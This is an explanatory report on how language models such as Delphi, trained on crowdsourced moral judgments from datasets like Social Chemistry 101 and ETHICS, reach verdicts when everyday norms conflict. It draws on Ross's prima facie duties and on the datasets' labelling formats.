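# How language models trained on crowdsourced moral judgments weigh competing norms

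## What are these systems, and when do norms compete?

Since 2020, researchers have paid online workers to write down everyday social rules and judge everyday acts, then trained language models to reproduce those judgments. The best known is Delphi. A team centred on the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built it to predict what people in the United States would think of an act, given a short description. Some acts, such as "helping a friend", are easy to judge, but others involve two competing rules. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues) gives the example of "lying to protect my loved one's feelings", where "it is wrong to lie" competes with "it is wrong to hurt your loved ones".

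Delphi still has to return a single verdict, made up of a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". For the kind lie, "bad" puts honesty first, "good" puts the loved one's feelings first, and "discretionary" leaves the choice to the person. So every verdict on such a case implies some priority between the two norms, even though nobody wrote one down. The questions are where that priority comes from, whether it changes with the circumstances, and whether a crowd's judgments could ever justify it.

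### Kinds of norm

*The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for its members in different situations. These include rules against theft and breaking promises, as well as rules about how close to stand to someone during a conversation. How best to classify norms is much debated, but a few working definitions are enough here.

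A moral rule is a norm that people judge it wrong to break for a reason such as harm or unfairness, even if local custom or an authority allows it. The rule against punching people is an example, because punching someone in the office would still be wrong if a manager allowed it.

A convention is a norm that holds because a group follows it, and that the group could change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Social Norms* (2011) gives as examples placing the fork to the left of the plate, dress codes and sign languages. A person's reason to follow any of these depends on expecting others to follow it too. A sign language that nobody else uses, for example, is no good for communicating. The philosopher David Lewis modelled conventions as solutions to coordination problems, in which more than one arrangement would work, but once people have settled on one, anyone who departs from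 it is worse off. Norms of cooperation differ because someone who expects everyone else to do their share may be tempted to skip their own, so the expectation that others will conform is not enough to secure conformity. Whether a sharp line separates conventions from moral rules is disputed, and Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on both together.

Norms can also be divided into descriptive norms, which are what people usually do, and injunctive norms, which are what people approve of or require. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated the two in a study of littering. They put handbills on the windscreens of cars in a hospital parking garage and watched whether 139 returning visitors littered. The researchers had either cleaned the garage floor beforehand or covered it with rubbish. Disapproval of littering was widespread in either case, yet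 41% of visitors littered when the floor was dirty and 11% when it was clean. The gap was widest, 54% against 6%, when an accomplice had just dropped a handbill in front of the visitors, which drew their attention to the state of the floor.

This distinction matters when collecting norms from a crowd, because ordinary words like "expected" blur the two senses. In *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) asked workers when a behaviour would be "expected". They defined the label to cover both what duty requires and what people consider highly likely, so a worker who chose it could have meant either.

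A norm conflict arises when two norms apply and no available act satisfies both. A convention can conflict with a moral rule. For example, people should be quiet in a library, but someone who sees a fire there should shout. Two social expectations can also conflict. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who wants to call the police on a neighbour, where the norm of reporting crimes favours calling and the norm of being friends with one's neighbours favours not calling.

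The word "available" matters in the definition. If the person with the easily hurt relative could say something both true and kind, the norms would not conflict, and failing to say it would only be tactless. A six-word description of an act rarely includes what else the person could have done, so readers make their own assumptions, which may differ.

### What it means to weigh norms

The standard vocabulary for such cases comes from the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) imagined that he had promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, then found that he could prevent a serious accident or help its victims by breaking the appointment. He thought he should break it, but that the promise still counted for something, and he wanted a theory that could account for both judgments.

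Ross answered by distinguishing two meanings of "duty". A prima facie duty is a feature of an act that counts in its favour, such as the fact that it keeps a promise, and that would settle the matter if no other morally significant feature were present. A duty proper is what one ought to do given all the morally significant features of the act. Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie" because it suggests a first impression that might turn out to be an illusion, whereas he meant something real in the situation that other things can outweigh. His provisional list of prima facie duties included keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring others.

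In this report, "weighing" means moving from prima facie considerations to an overall judgment about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *William David Ross* (2010) illustrates the procedure with a choice between meeting a friend for coffee, as promised, and staying to give first aid at a road accident. One first lists the available acts, then identifies every respect in which each is prima facie right or wrong. Meeting the friend keeps the promise but leaves the victims without help, while giving first aid helps the victims but breaks the promise. One then judges the balance of right and wrong for each act and compares the balances. Ross concluded that one should help the victims.

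The kind lie can be analyzed in the same way. Ross thought a lie was prima facie wrong because it injures the person who hears it and because anyone who enters a conversation implicitly promises to speak truthfully. But a kind lie also spares someone pain. These considerations apply to both a lie about a haircut and a lie about a medical diagnosis, but the first does the listener little harm and the second may do a great deal, so the balance could easily be different.

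Under a fixed ranking, one norm takes priority over the other in all circumstances. Kant, as Ross read him, held that we may never break duties such as truth-telling and promise-keeping to fulfil duties such as relieving distress. The political philosopher John Rawls put his two principles of justice in "lexical" order, as a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Under his ordering, no gain in fair distribution, however large, can justify even a slight violation of a basic right.

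Ross accepted that some duties are normally stronger than others. Suppose keeping a promise to Edward would do 100 units of good, and breaking it would do 101 units of good for James. Ross thought one should keep the promise, and that only a much larger difference would justify breaking it. A fixed ranking that put promises first would forbid breaking it however large the difference.

A fixed ranking gives a definite answer to any conflict between the norms it ranks, but it implies that a trivial breach of the higher norm is always worse than a disastrous breach of the lower one, which is hard to believe. Weighing the norms avoids that implication but gives no definite answer. Ross admitted that he had no general rules for comparing the strength of duties, and that a judgment about a particular case is only ever a probable opinion. Rawls objected that a theory without such rules is "but half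 a conception".

Jiang and colleagues treat this missing half as a reason to learn from examples. If principles conflict and no conclusive method resolves the conflict, programming the principles into a machine will not achieve much, but a large collection of human judgments might show how people weigh them, even if nobody can state the pattern. That is a reasonable hope, but verdicts alone don't fully reveal the reasoning behind them. Some of Ross's opponents held that the only basic duty is to produce as much good as possible, and that promises bind more tightly when more good depends on them. They too would send the first-aider to the accident, so agreement on that verdict cannot distinguish their view from Ross's.

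A fixed ranking of norms can also produce verdicts that look like weighing. According to Jiang and colleagues, Delphi returns "it's wrong" for killing a bear, "it's okay" for killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" for killing a bear to please a child. These answers depend on the purpose of the act, but a ranking that puts saving a child above sparing a bear, and sparing a bear above pleasing a child, would yield the same three. To distinguish weighing from ranking, one has to keep the same pair of norms and change how much is at stake on each side, as Ross did when he set a trivial appointment against a serious accident.

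### From a crowd's judgments to a model's verdicts

These projects crowdsource moral judgments by breaking a large job into small tasks and paying people, called crowdworkers, to do them through a website such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. For Social Chemistry 101, a worker read a one-sentence situation and wrote one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind. Each rule joins a judgment to an action, as in "It is unacceptable to injure a person". In other tasks, workers judge a whole act or decide whether somebody else's judgment is plausible.

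In Ross's terms, these tasks collect different things. A rule of thumb is close to a prima facie duty, since it gives one consideration without its weight against others. A judgment on a whole act is closer to a duty proper, since the worker has already done any weighing and reports only the result.

People disagree, so researchers often give the same item to several workers and use the most common answer as the majority label. For instance, when Jiang and colleagues had people check a sample of 1,000 of Delphi's answers, three workers rated each one and the majority decided. A two-to-one vote therefore produces the same label as a unanimous one. This loses very little information about an act like helping a friend, but in a norm conflict it may lose the most interesting fact about the case, that people disagreed.

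The label also depends on who the crowdworkers were. In *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022) note that US Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger and better educated than the US population, with lower incomes and a smaller share of non-white people. Jiang and colleagues describe their sources as mainly educated, white American crowdworkers, and say that publishing these judgments does not mean endorsing them.

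The model that learns from the moral labels is a pretrained language model, a large artificial neural network that has already learned from a great deal of text. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, describes the usual method. The network receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the error until the predictions are very good. Delphi started from T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, which learned by filling in missing stretches of text instead of always continuing it. With either method, the network learns a good deal about how people talk about lying, bears and libraries before it is trained on moral labels.

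Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For Delphi, each example paired a description with an answer that the researchers had derived from crowdworkers' judgments. When the network answers a description such as "speaking loudly in a library", training adjusts its parameters to make the crowd's answer more likely next time. After many such adjustments, the network also predicts the crowd's answer for descriptions that were not in the training set. The adjustments depend only on the network's answer, so it doesn't have to list or compare the competing norms.

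### The main projects and their dates

Social Chemistry 101 appeared in 2020, with 292,000 rules of thumb about 104,000 situations. The Allen Institute for AI released Delphi on 14 October 2021, with a paper and a public website. Delphi's training set, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds 1.7 million judgments and draws heavily on Social Chemistry 101. According to Fraser and colleagues, social media users began posting flawed answers almost immediately, and the team then changed the website to stress that Delphi was a research demo and updated the software to stop racist and sexist verdicts. The website received over four million queries, according to a later version of the original paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021).

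NormBank, released in 2023, is a different dataset from the similarly named Commonsense Norm Bank. It contains 155,000 norms, each tied to a setting, people's roles and other conditions. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the journal version of the Delphi study in January 2025, more than three years after the demo.

By then most people who sought moral advice from a machine were using a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, which companies train differently. Millière describes two stages after pretraining. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of requests and suitable responses. In preference fine-tuning, people or other models compare several responses to the same request. In one common version, a separate reward model learns to predict which responses human raters prefer, and further training pushes the assistant towards responses that score well. The raters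 compare whole replies to a user and look for ones that are helpful, honest and harmless, whereas the workers behind Delphi mostly judged acts and statements.

Many studies now examine how such assistants handle moral questions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. Results from assistants are a useful comparison because a weakness found in both Delphi and the assistants probably does not come from the Commonsense Norm Bank alone. But they do not describe Delphi, and an assistant that handles the kind lie well may have learned to do so from something other than a crowd's labels.

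## What did crowdworkers record about conflicting norms?

Jiang and colleagues took about 1.5 million of the 1.7 million judgments in Delphi's training set from Social Chemistry 101, so most of what Delphi could learn about competing norms came from that project's workers. Forbes and colleagues, who ran the project, wanted to describe people's norms rather than prescribe any, and they expected the norms to conflict. The workers did write down conflicting rules, but nobody asked them which rule should take priority.

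### From a one-line situation to a rule

The 104,000 situations are single sentences from four sources. About 32,000 are titles of posts on the Reddit forum r/confessions, and 30,000 are titles from r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Another 30,000 are sentences from ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. Some contain an obvious conflict, such as "not wanting to hangout with sick girlfriend", but others, such as a sentence about a photojournalist who is proud of his job, contain hardly any.

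A post's title leaves out most of the facts that would decide a conflict. On r/AmITheAsshole, other members also vote on who was in the wrong, but Forbes and colleagues took only the titles, not the votes. Because the votes were verdicts on whole cases, they came closer to settling conflicts than anything else in the source material.

Later users of the data have had to fill in the missing facts. For *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the rules about fairness and cheating. The situations for these rules averaged only 11 words, so they had a language model expand each one into a scenario of about 250 words. Any extra circumstances therefore came from that model, not from crowdworkers.

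Workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb for these situations, fewer than three per situation, with an average length of ten words. Their instructions were to explain the basics of good and bad behaviour as if to a five-year-old, in rules that made sense without the situation and applied to other situations too. For someone who had not tipped a cashier last Tuesday, an acceptable rule was that it is usually OK not to tip cashiers in retail or grocery stores. "It's rude to be cheap" was too vague, and a rule that mentioned last Tuesday was too specific.

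A worker who wrote several rules had to express a different idea in each and could not simply invert another rule. For example, "it's irresponsible to avoid your chores" and "it's responsible to do your chores" would count as one idea.

These instructions are sensible for collecting reusable norms, but they make it hard to record how conflicts between norms are resolved. Adults usually teach a small child that hitting is wrong before they explain self-defence. The tipping rule shows that workers could include a condition, so a worker could have written that it is OK to break a promise in an emergency. But a rule detailed enough to settle one particular case would be too specific. Asking for distinct ideas allows opposing rules but doesn't require them.

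Workers often didn't record conflicting norms. In *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media*, Lee and Goldwasser (2022) found that many of the r/AmITheAsshole situations they used had few rules, most of which supported only one side. They give a case with rules on both sides, in which the narrator asks someone at the gym to stop talking to them. Under one rule, people may not want new friends, which is okay, and under another, they should be kind to extroverts who try to chat. To get both sides in other situations, Lee and Goldwasser changed the judgment words, turning "It is okay" into "It is not okay", and fixed the number of rules at five per situation. Many of the opposing rules in their version therefore came from word substitution rather than from workers.

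### Punching a friend who stole from me

Forbes and colleagues illustrate their approach with the situation "Punching a friend who stole from me", which has four rules:

- It is unacceptable to injure a person.
- People should not steal from others.
- It is bad to betray a friend.
- It is OK to want to take revenge.

The rules about injury and revenge apply to the narrator, and those about theft and betrayal apply to the friend. The four rules don't strictly conflict, though most readers will see a conflict between not hurting people and getting even. The last rule allows *wanting* revenge but leaves open whether it is OK to take it, so the narrator can stay furious without punching anyone and still follow all four rules.

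The theft may still partly excuse the punch, but the list doesn't show how much. Someone could agree that all four rules matter and think the punch was plainly wrong, wrong but understandable, or even deserved.

Another of their examples, which also appears in University of Washington course slides, comes closer to a real conflict. The narrator asks her boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex. One rule is that it's not right to tell another person who to spend time with. Another is that it's okay to ask a partner to stop doing something that makes you uncomfortable. Her request fits both descriptions, so it is wrong under the first rule and fine under the second. The judgment depends largely on whether she is asking or telling him, which the situation doesn't make clear.

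In both examples, the data are a list of rules. The copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site that hosts machine-learning data, has 25 columns, and each row holds one worker's analysis of one rule. Rows about the same situation share its text and an identifier. No column records whether two rules conflict, which one prevails or what the overall verdict on the situation is. To find the conflicts, someone would have to read the rules and work out which ones oppose each other.

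The decision not to make workers pick a winner between conflicting norms is defensible. They would have had to judge from a headline, and their picks would mostly have reflected what they imagined about the rest of the story. But anyone who needs to know which norm takes priority has to get that from another source. Nguyen and colleagues tested their models on dilemmas such as an AI assistant discovering a secret that its user is keeping from a partner. They took from Social Chemistry 101 the rule that partners have a right to the truth, but they decided for themselves that the safe action was to keep the secret.

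There is also some evidence that knowing the rules does little to help predict the final verdict. Lee and Goldwasser trained models to predict whether each of 30 active Reddit users would find an act acceptable. They scored the models by macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and counts both answers equally. Random guessing scored 48.8 out of 100, and their better model without the rules scored 59.1. Adding the rules raised this to 59.7, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. Adding the user's earlier comments as well raised it to 61.1. This evidence is weak because the dataset was small and many of the rules were artificial, but it is what we should expect if the rules list the considerations and each judge decides how to weigh them.

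### What workers recorded about each rule

Workers then labeled each rule on 12 attributes. Some of these tie the rule to the situation, such as which character should follow it and whether that character is performing the action. The table lists the attributes that matter most for conflicts.

| Attribute | What the worker had to say | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Category | What kind of rule it is | Morality or ethics, social norm, advice, plain description |
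| Moral foundation | Which moral concerns it involves | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity |
| Anticipated agreement | What share of people probably agree | Almost no one, 5–25%, about 50%, 75–90%, over 90% |
| Social judgment | How the rule judges the action | Five steps from very bad to very good |
| Legality | How legal the action is where the worker lives | Legal, tolerated or dependent on circumstances, illegal |
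| Cultural pressure | How much pressure the worker, or people they know, feel | Five steps from strong pressure against to strong pressure for |

Forbes and colleagues told workers to transcribe the social judgment already in the rule, not their own. A worker who thought the rule was mistaken could show this only by choosing a low figure for anticipated agreement. So "very bad" is one worker's reading of a rule that another worker usually wrote, and the agreement figure is a guess about what other people think. Workers did not directly record whether they thought the act in the situation was wrong.

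The answers on cultural pressure record whether a culture encourages an action or frowns on it. This is an injunctive norm in the usual sense, because it concerns approval and disapproval, but Forbes and colleagues link it to descriptive norms, which they describe as what people are socially influenced to do. No attribute records how often people do the action, so these data would not show a clash between disapproval and common practice, as in the littered parking garage.

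The categories could in principle help separate moral rules from conventions, but workers could choose more than one, and they often disagreed. One rule in the release is "Making dinner is economical as opposed to eating out." Of the 22 workers who labelled it, ten chose only description, six chose only advice, and three chose both. One chose social norm, one chose social norm and advice, and one chose morality and description.

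That rule belongs to a subset that *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) describes as 400 rules, 100 from each of the four sources, with labels from 50 workers each. According to *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026), an initial five workers had disagreed strongly on these rules. Researchers can see the whole spread of answers for each rule, which a majority label would hide. However, each spread covers only one rule, so it can show that people differ over whether that rule is widely accepted, but not which of two rules they would follow. And if cooking dinner counts as highly controversial, workers must have disagreed partly about how to fill in the form.

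### Bad, unpopular and forbidden are different things

Forbes and colleagues plotted the rules to show how judgment, agreement and pressure diverge. They scored social judgment from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good) and anticipated agreement from 0 (almost no one) to 4 (nearly everyone). They then multiplied the two scores and plotted the product against cultural pressure, which runs from −2 to +2. The product ranges from −8, for an action that nearly everyone would call very bad, to +8, for one that nearly everyone would call very good.

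For most of the rules, people feel roughly as much pressure to do or avoid something as they think it good or bad. Illegal acts are mostly judged bad and carry strong pressure against them. But many rules don't fit this pattern. Most people judge some actions good or bad but feel no pressure either way, and they feel strong pressure about some actions they consider morally neutral. Wearing clothes, an example from the instructions to workers, is judged merely "expected/OK" but has strong pressure behind it. A model that learned only from people's sense of pressure would therefore treat breaking some customs as a grave wrong.

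The product of judgment and agreement can't be read as the weight of a norm, so that the norm with the more extreme score outweighs the other, because it mixes how bad an act is with how many people think so. Littering, which the instructions class as "bad", would score −1 × 4 = −4 if nearly everyone agreed. An act that half of people thought very bad would also score −2 × 2 = −4, but it would be odd to conclude that the two norms have equal weight. An act that almost no one thinks very bad scores 0, as does an act that everyone thinks is fine. Forbes and colleagues admit that multiplying these scales is an abuse of notation and offer the plots only as illustrations.

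Social pressure also doesn't show which norm should take priority, because communities can put strong pressure on people over minor matters. People feel strong pressure to wear clothes in public, but someone who runs undressed out of a burning house has done nothing wrong.

Both have a deeper problem because a score rates one action on its own, while the priority of one norm over another depends on the circumstances. If "breaking a promise" has a single score, that score is the same whether the promise was to meet for coffee or to donate a kidney. Letting the higher score win would therefore rank the rules in a fixed order, with many ties.

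*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (2022), which applies rules of thumb to chatbot replies, adds a rating of how severe it is to break each rule. It also recognises that several conflicting rules can apply to one reply. Severity is closer to weight than agreement or pressure is, because it concerns how much a breach matters. But each rating covers only one rule, so it doesn't show how severe a breach must be for that rule to override another.

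### A model that writes rules

Forbes and colleagues fine-tuned several pretrained language models on the dataset and called the result the Neural Norm Transformer. It does not judge situations. Given a situation, it writes a rule of thumb and predicts the rule's attributes. The starting point is the probability of everything the workers recorded about a situation, which splits into two factors (the vertical bar means "given"):

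p(rule, action, all attributes | situation) = p(rule, rule attributes | situation) × p(action, action attributes | rule, rule attributes, situation)

The action is too easy to predict when the model is given the rule, because the action is nearly a copy of part of the rule. For example, the rule "It is rude to run a blender at 5am" includes the action "running a blender at 5am". So the researchers removed the rule from the factor for the action and trained separate models to predict the action and its attributes from the situation alone.

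For training, the researchers turned every attribute value into a special token and joined the situation, attributes and rule into one string. Training raises the probability the model gives to each string in the dataset, which is the product of its next-token probabilities. By leaving out or reordering parts of the string, the researchers could train one model on several tasks, such as labelling an existing rule or writing a new rule with requested attributes.

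Each training string contains one situation and one rule. Two opposing rules for the same situation become two strings with the same beginning. The model can only divide its probability between them, and training never requires it to compare them. If, across many situations like the punch, 70 rules in 100 condemned hurting people and 30 excused anger, a well-trained model would write the two kinds in about those proportions. The proportions reflect how readily workers thought of each rule, not how much it should count. A user can also request a rule with the judgment "bad" or "good", so the model can supply rules for both sides of a conflict.

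Human judges then rated how well the models' output matched the intended attributes. The measure was micro-F1, which pools correct and incorrect labels into one score from 0 to 1. Forbes and colleagues report scores from 0.28 to 0.91 across attributes, but the high scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. The table compares the largest model, GPT-2 XL, with rules picked at random, on the harder task in which the researchers specified the attributes in advance.

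| Attribute | Random rule | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Something one does, or something that happens to one | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Legality | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Category | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Social judgment | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Cultural pressure | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| Agreement with the rule | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Whether the character is doing the action | 0.01 | 0.28 |

A randomly chosen rule matches the requested legality 74% as well as a perfect model would, presumably because most everyday actions are legal, and GPT-2 XL does no better. GPT-2 XL clearly learned something about judgment and pressure, but it scored only about half of the maximum on them. On agreement, it did slightly worse than a randomly chosen rule.

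The model did much better at finding relevant rules. On a scale from 1 to 3, judges rated its rules 2.65 for relevance to the situation, compared with 1.20 for random rules. So in 2020 these models could name relevant considerations but were poor at producing one of a specified strength. A modern model would probably match the attributes better, but it would have the same lists to learn from.

### Three related datasets

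In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 45 datasets and traced the great majority back to Social Chemistry 101, ETHICS and Scruples, a collection of Reddit disputes. Many datasets therefore share the gaps in a few early formats. Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi on Social Chemistry 101 merged with three smaller sources: ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Bias Frames.

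*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of over 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. It excludes ambiguous dilemmas. Several workers relabelled each example, and the researchers discarded examples with low agreement. They kept longer cases from Reddit only if they had at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have to do it. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories, also leaves out examples that split its raters.

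One part of ETHICS can include conflicts between norms, as long as the answer is clear. One character makes a request, such as "Could you walk my dog now?", and another gives an excuse, such as that the dog had a walk 30 minutes ago or that the neighbours don't walk theirs. The label shows whether the excuse is reasonable. Of everything in these datasets, these labels are the closest to a record of which consideration prevails. But some excuses remove the reason for the request rather than outweigh it. For example, a dog that has just been out doesn't need another walk. Clausen and colleagues object that Hendrycks and colleagues left it to crowdworkers to turn moral theories into examples, and that many of the examples look more like etiquette or personal preference.

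Hendrycks and colleagues also set aside about 1,000 contentious Reddit cases to test whether a model would be less certain about cases that divide people. Their best model was less certain about a contentious case than a clear one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) rules out norm conflicts by design. Each of its 12,000 crowdsourced stories has seven sentences: one norm, a situation, a character's goal, and two actions with their consequences. Both actions achieve the goal, but only one respects the norm. For example, James wants to tire out his dog, and he can walk her for an hour on or off the leash. The norm conflicts at most with convenience. The crowdworkers also tended to give good actions good consequences. A classifier given an action's consequence correctly labeled the action as moral or immoral 98–99% of the time,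 so the stories contain few cases in which doing the right thing turns out badly. The researchers took the norms from Social Chemistry 101 and left out the controversial ones.

For *Social Bias Frames*, Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) had three workers label each of 44,671 social media posts. The workers recorded whether a post was offensive, whether its author meant to offend, whether it was lewd, which group it targeted and what it implied about that group. They also guessed whether the author belonged to the group, because a slur can mean something different when members use it among themselves. Membership might change the verdict on a post, but the workers had no field for a competing norm. Nearly a third of the posts came from Reddit forums for dark, mean or offensive jokes, and a worker who thought the humour counted in a post's favour could not record that.

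## How does Delphi reach one verdict when norms conflict?

When norms conflict, Delphi predicts the answer that best fits its training examples, as it does for any other description. No step lists the norms that apply or compares their strength. Jiang and colleagues made the examples by converting the four source datasets into a single format, which limited what Delphi could learn about conflicts.

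### Turning rules into questions and answers

The Commonsense Norm Bank has 1,670,620 items, nearly all in two formats. In the free-form format, the input describes an act and the answer is a class and a short phrase. In the yes/no format, the input is a moral statement and the answer agrees or disagrees with it. Jiang and colleagues give these counts for each source:

| Source | Free-form items | Yes/no items |
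|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | 971,620 | 477,514 |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | none |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,242 | none |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | none |

The other 28,296 items come from Scruples and are questions about which of two acts is more acceptable. The researchers left them out of their main results because they did not intend people to use Delphi for comparisons.

The researchers made each free-form item from Social Chemistry 101 by extracting the action from a rule of thumb. They took the class from the rule's social judgment, reduced from five steps to three, and the phrase from the rule's own wording. They then used templates to produce four versions of each item. For example, two versions of one item are "change plans if there's a good reason" and the same text as a question. The other two add the original situation, in which someone is annoyed by a spontaneous change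 of plans. All four have the answer "it's okay".

Actions from Moral Stories have six versions, because the templates could add the character's intention as well as the situation. In one story, Mike goes to a boxing gym to hit heavy bags. The longer versions add that he failed a big test and wants to release his frustration. The answer is "it's fine" in all six.

The figure of 1.7 million therefore exaggerates how many separate judgments the dataset contains. Dividing each free-form count by the number of versions leaves about 290,000 labelled acts, most of them from Social Chemistry 101. The yes/no items reuse the same rules, each appearing once as a worker wrote it and once with its judgment reversed by a program. For example, the reversed rule "it's wrong to turn down trips you don't want to attend" has the answer "no, it's ok".

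When the templates attach a situation to an action, the label never changes, which is important for norm conflicts. About half of the free-form items have a situation attached. For the woman who asked her boyfriend to stop being friends with his ex, the templates would turn the two opposing rules into two groups of items about the same situation, one labelled bad and the other acceptable. Each label applies to the action in one rule, and no item has a label for whether her request was all right.

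Circumstances can affect the label when they are part of the action, as in "change plans if there's a good reason". The short scenarios in ETHICS also describe whole acts, so some could show one consideration overriding another. But Hendrycks and colleagues removed the ambiguous cases, and each of the Moral Stories has only one norm. Delphi's training examples therefore include some conflicts with an obvious answer, but few that would show the point at which one norm starts to outweigh another.

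### From a description to a verdict

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from Unicorn, a version of the T5 model that some of the same researchers had already fine-tuned on several sets of commonsense questions. Moral judgments often depend on knowing how the world works. For instance, to judge whether it is all right to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin, one has to know that live wires are dangerous. The extra fine-tuning made little difference to the scores. Delphi distinguished bad acts from other acts 93.5% of the time with it and 93.3% without it.

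Delphi writes its answer as a single string of text containing a tagged number for the class (1 for good, 0 for discretionary, −1 for bad) and a tagged phrase such as "it's rude". As with Forbes and colleagues' rule-writing model, training raises the probability of the stored text, which here is the answer given the description. Each update used 16 examples, and four passes through the training set took about 72 hours.

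Delphi has no step that compares norms, so any weighing has to happen implicitly, through associations the network has learned between descriptions and labels. For example, descriptions that mention lying are mostly labeled bad, and those that mention protecting someone's feelings are mostly labeled good. A network with 11 billion parameters can also learn which labels go with combinations of words, so it could in principle behave as if it were weighing one norm against another.

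Delphi's lack of an explicit step for weighing norms is not a decisive objection. Ross had no general rules for comparing duties either, and people often judge a case before they can explain why. But Ross could say which duties he was comparing. A phrase from Delphi such as "it's rude" doesn't identify the competing norms, because it is a second label rather than a reason. For items from Moral Stories, ETHICS and Social Bias Frames, the researchers derived the phrases from each item's class, in some cases by drawing at random from a handwritten list, instead of collecting them from workers.

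A single verdict also doesn't show how close the decision was. The network does assign a probability to each class, and Jiang and colleagues used these probabilities in a story-writing experiment, choosing between possible next sentences by subtracting the probability of "bad" from that of "good". But a high probability mainly reflects how consistent the labels were for similar descriptions, and people may be much more divided than that. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, other language models show this kind of mismatch on dilemmas from the Moral Machine study. Their preferences tend to be almost deterministic, while people's answers are more graded.

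### The bear and the library

Delphi's verdict on killing a bear is "okay" if the purpose is to save a child but "wrong" if the purpose is to please one. Saving a child and pleasing a child are both good, but only the first changes the verdict. So the associations Delphi has learned are more specific than a rule that a good purpose excuses a bad act.

Delphi may have learned that saving a life matters more than sparing an animal, or only that killing is usually acceptable when a description mentions saving someone. One way to tell which is to increase the harm and keep the purpose the same. Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-3, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2020, called it "good" to explode a nuclear bomb to save your child. Delphi can make a similar mistake, since it accepts genocide "if it creates jobs". The bear verdicts are sensible, but they are weak evidence that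 Delphi compares the stakes on each side.

"Okay" may not be the only correct verdict on killing a bear to save a child. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people who prioritise "do not kill" and "save life" differently could reach different verdicts, but Delphi returns only one.

Another series of verdicts starts from the convention of keeping quiet in a library. The table gives Delphi's phrase for each version of "speaking loudly in a library" and how the added circumstance bears on that convention.

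| Added circumstance | Delphi's phrase | Bearing on the convention |
|---|---|---|
| None | It's rude | It applies as usual |
| The library is no longer in use | It's okay | There are no readers to disturb |
| You are mad at the librarian for no good reason | It's rude | It still applies |
| There is an earthquake | It's understandable | Safety outweighs it |
| The library is on fire | It's okay | Safety outweighs it |
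| You lied to others that the library is on fire | It's rude | There is no emergency to outweigh it |

Only the earthquake and the fire involve a conflict between norms. In the disused library, the convention no longer serves a purpose, so nothing needs to outweigh it. Delphi returns "okay" for both the library and the fire, so its answer doesn't show whether a norm was outweighed or had lost its purpose.

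The last row shows that the words "on fire" are not enough to make Delphi judge shouting acceptable. But "lied" is a strong cue that the act is wrong, so Delphi could get this case right without working out that there was no emergency. Its answer is also too mild, since most people would consider a false fire alarm worse than rude.

A third series, about ignoring phone calls, is harder to explain by single words. Ignoring a friend's call is "okay" during working hours and "rude" outside them. Ignoring a boss's call is "wrong" during working hours and "ok" outside them. Working hours make the verdict more favorable for the friend's call but less favorable for the boss's, which could not happen if each phrase added a fixed amount of approval or disapproval. Delphi also returns "okay" for ignoring the boss's call during working hours if one is in a meeting. It has evidently learned something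 about how these circumstances combine.

### The test on 259 situations

The researchers chose which of these series to publish, so the series can't show how often Delphi gets such cases right. To measure this, Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations by hand, starting from simple acts and adding or changing circumstances. Delphi matched people's judgments on 88.7% of them. GPT-3 scored 75.4% with three worked examples in its prompt and 72.6% with thirty. The researchers report Delphi's 16.1-point advantage over the lower GPT-3 score. Its advantage over the higher score is 13.3 points.

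GPT-3's verdict tended to stay the same as the descriptions became more complicated. For instance, GPT-3 and Delphi both gave negative verdicts on mowing the lawn late at night, but only Delphi rated it acceptable "if you live in the middle of nowhere".

In the 2025 paper's finer analysis, whenever a new circumstance changed people's judgment, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction. Agreement fell to 74.5% when Jiang and colleagues also counted the size of the change. For example, people may judge an act bad in general but good in an emergency. If Delphi's verdict moves only from bad to discretionary, it has moved in the right direction but not far enough.

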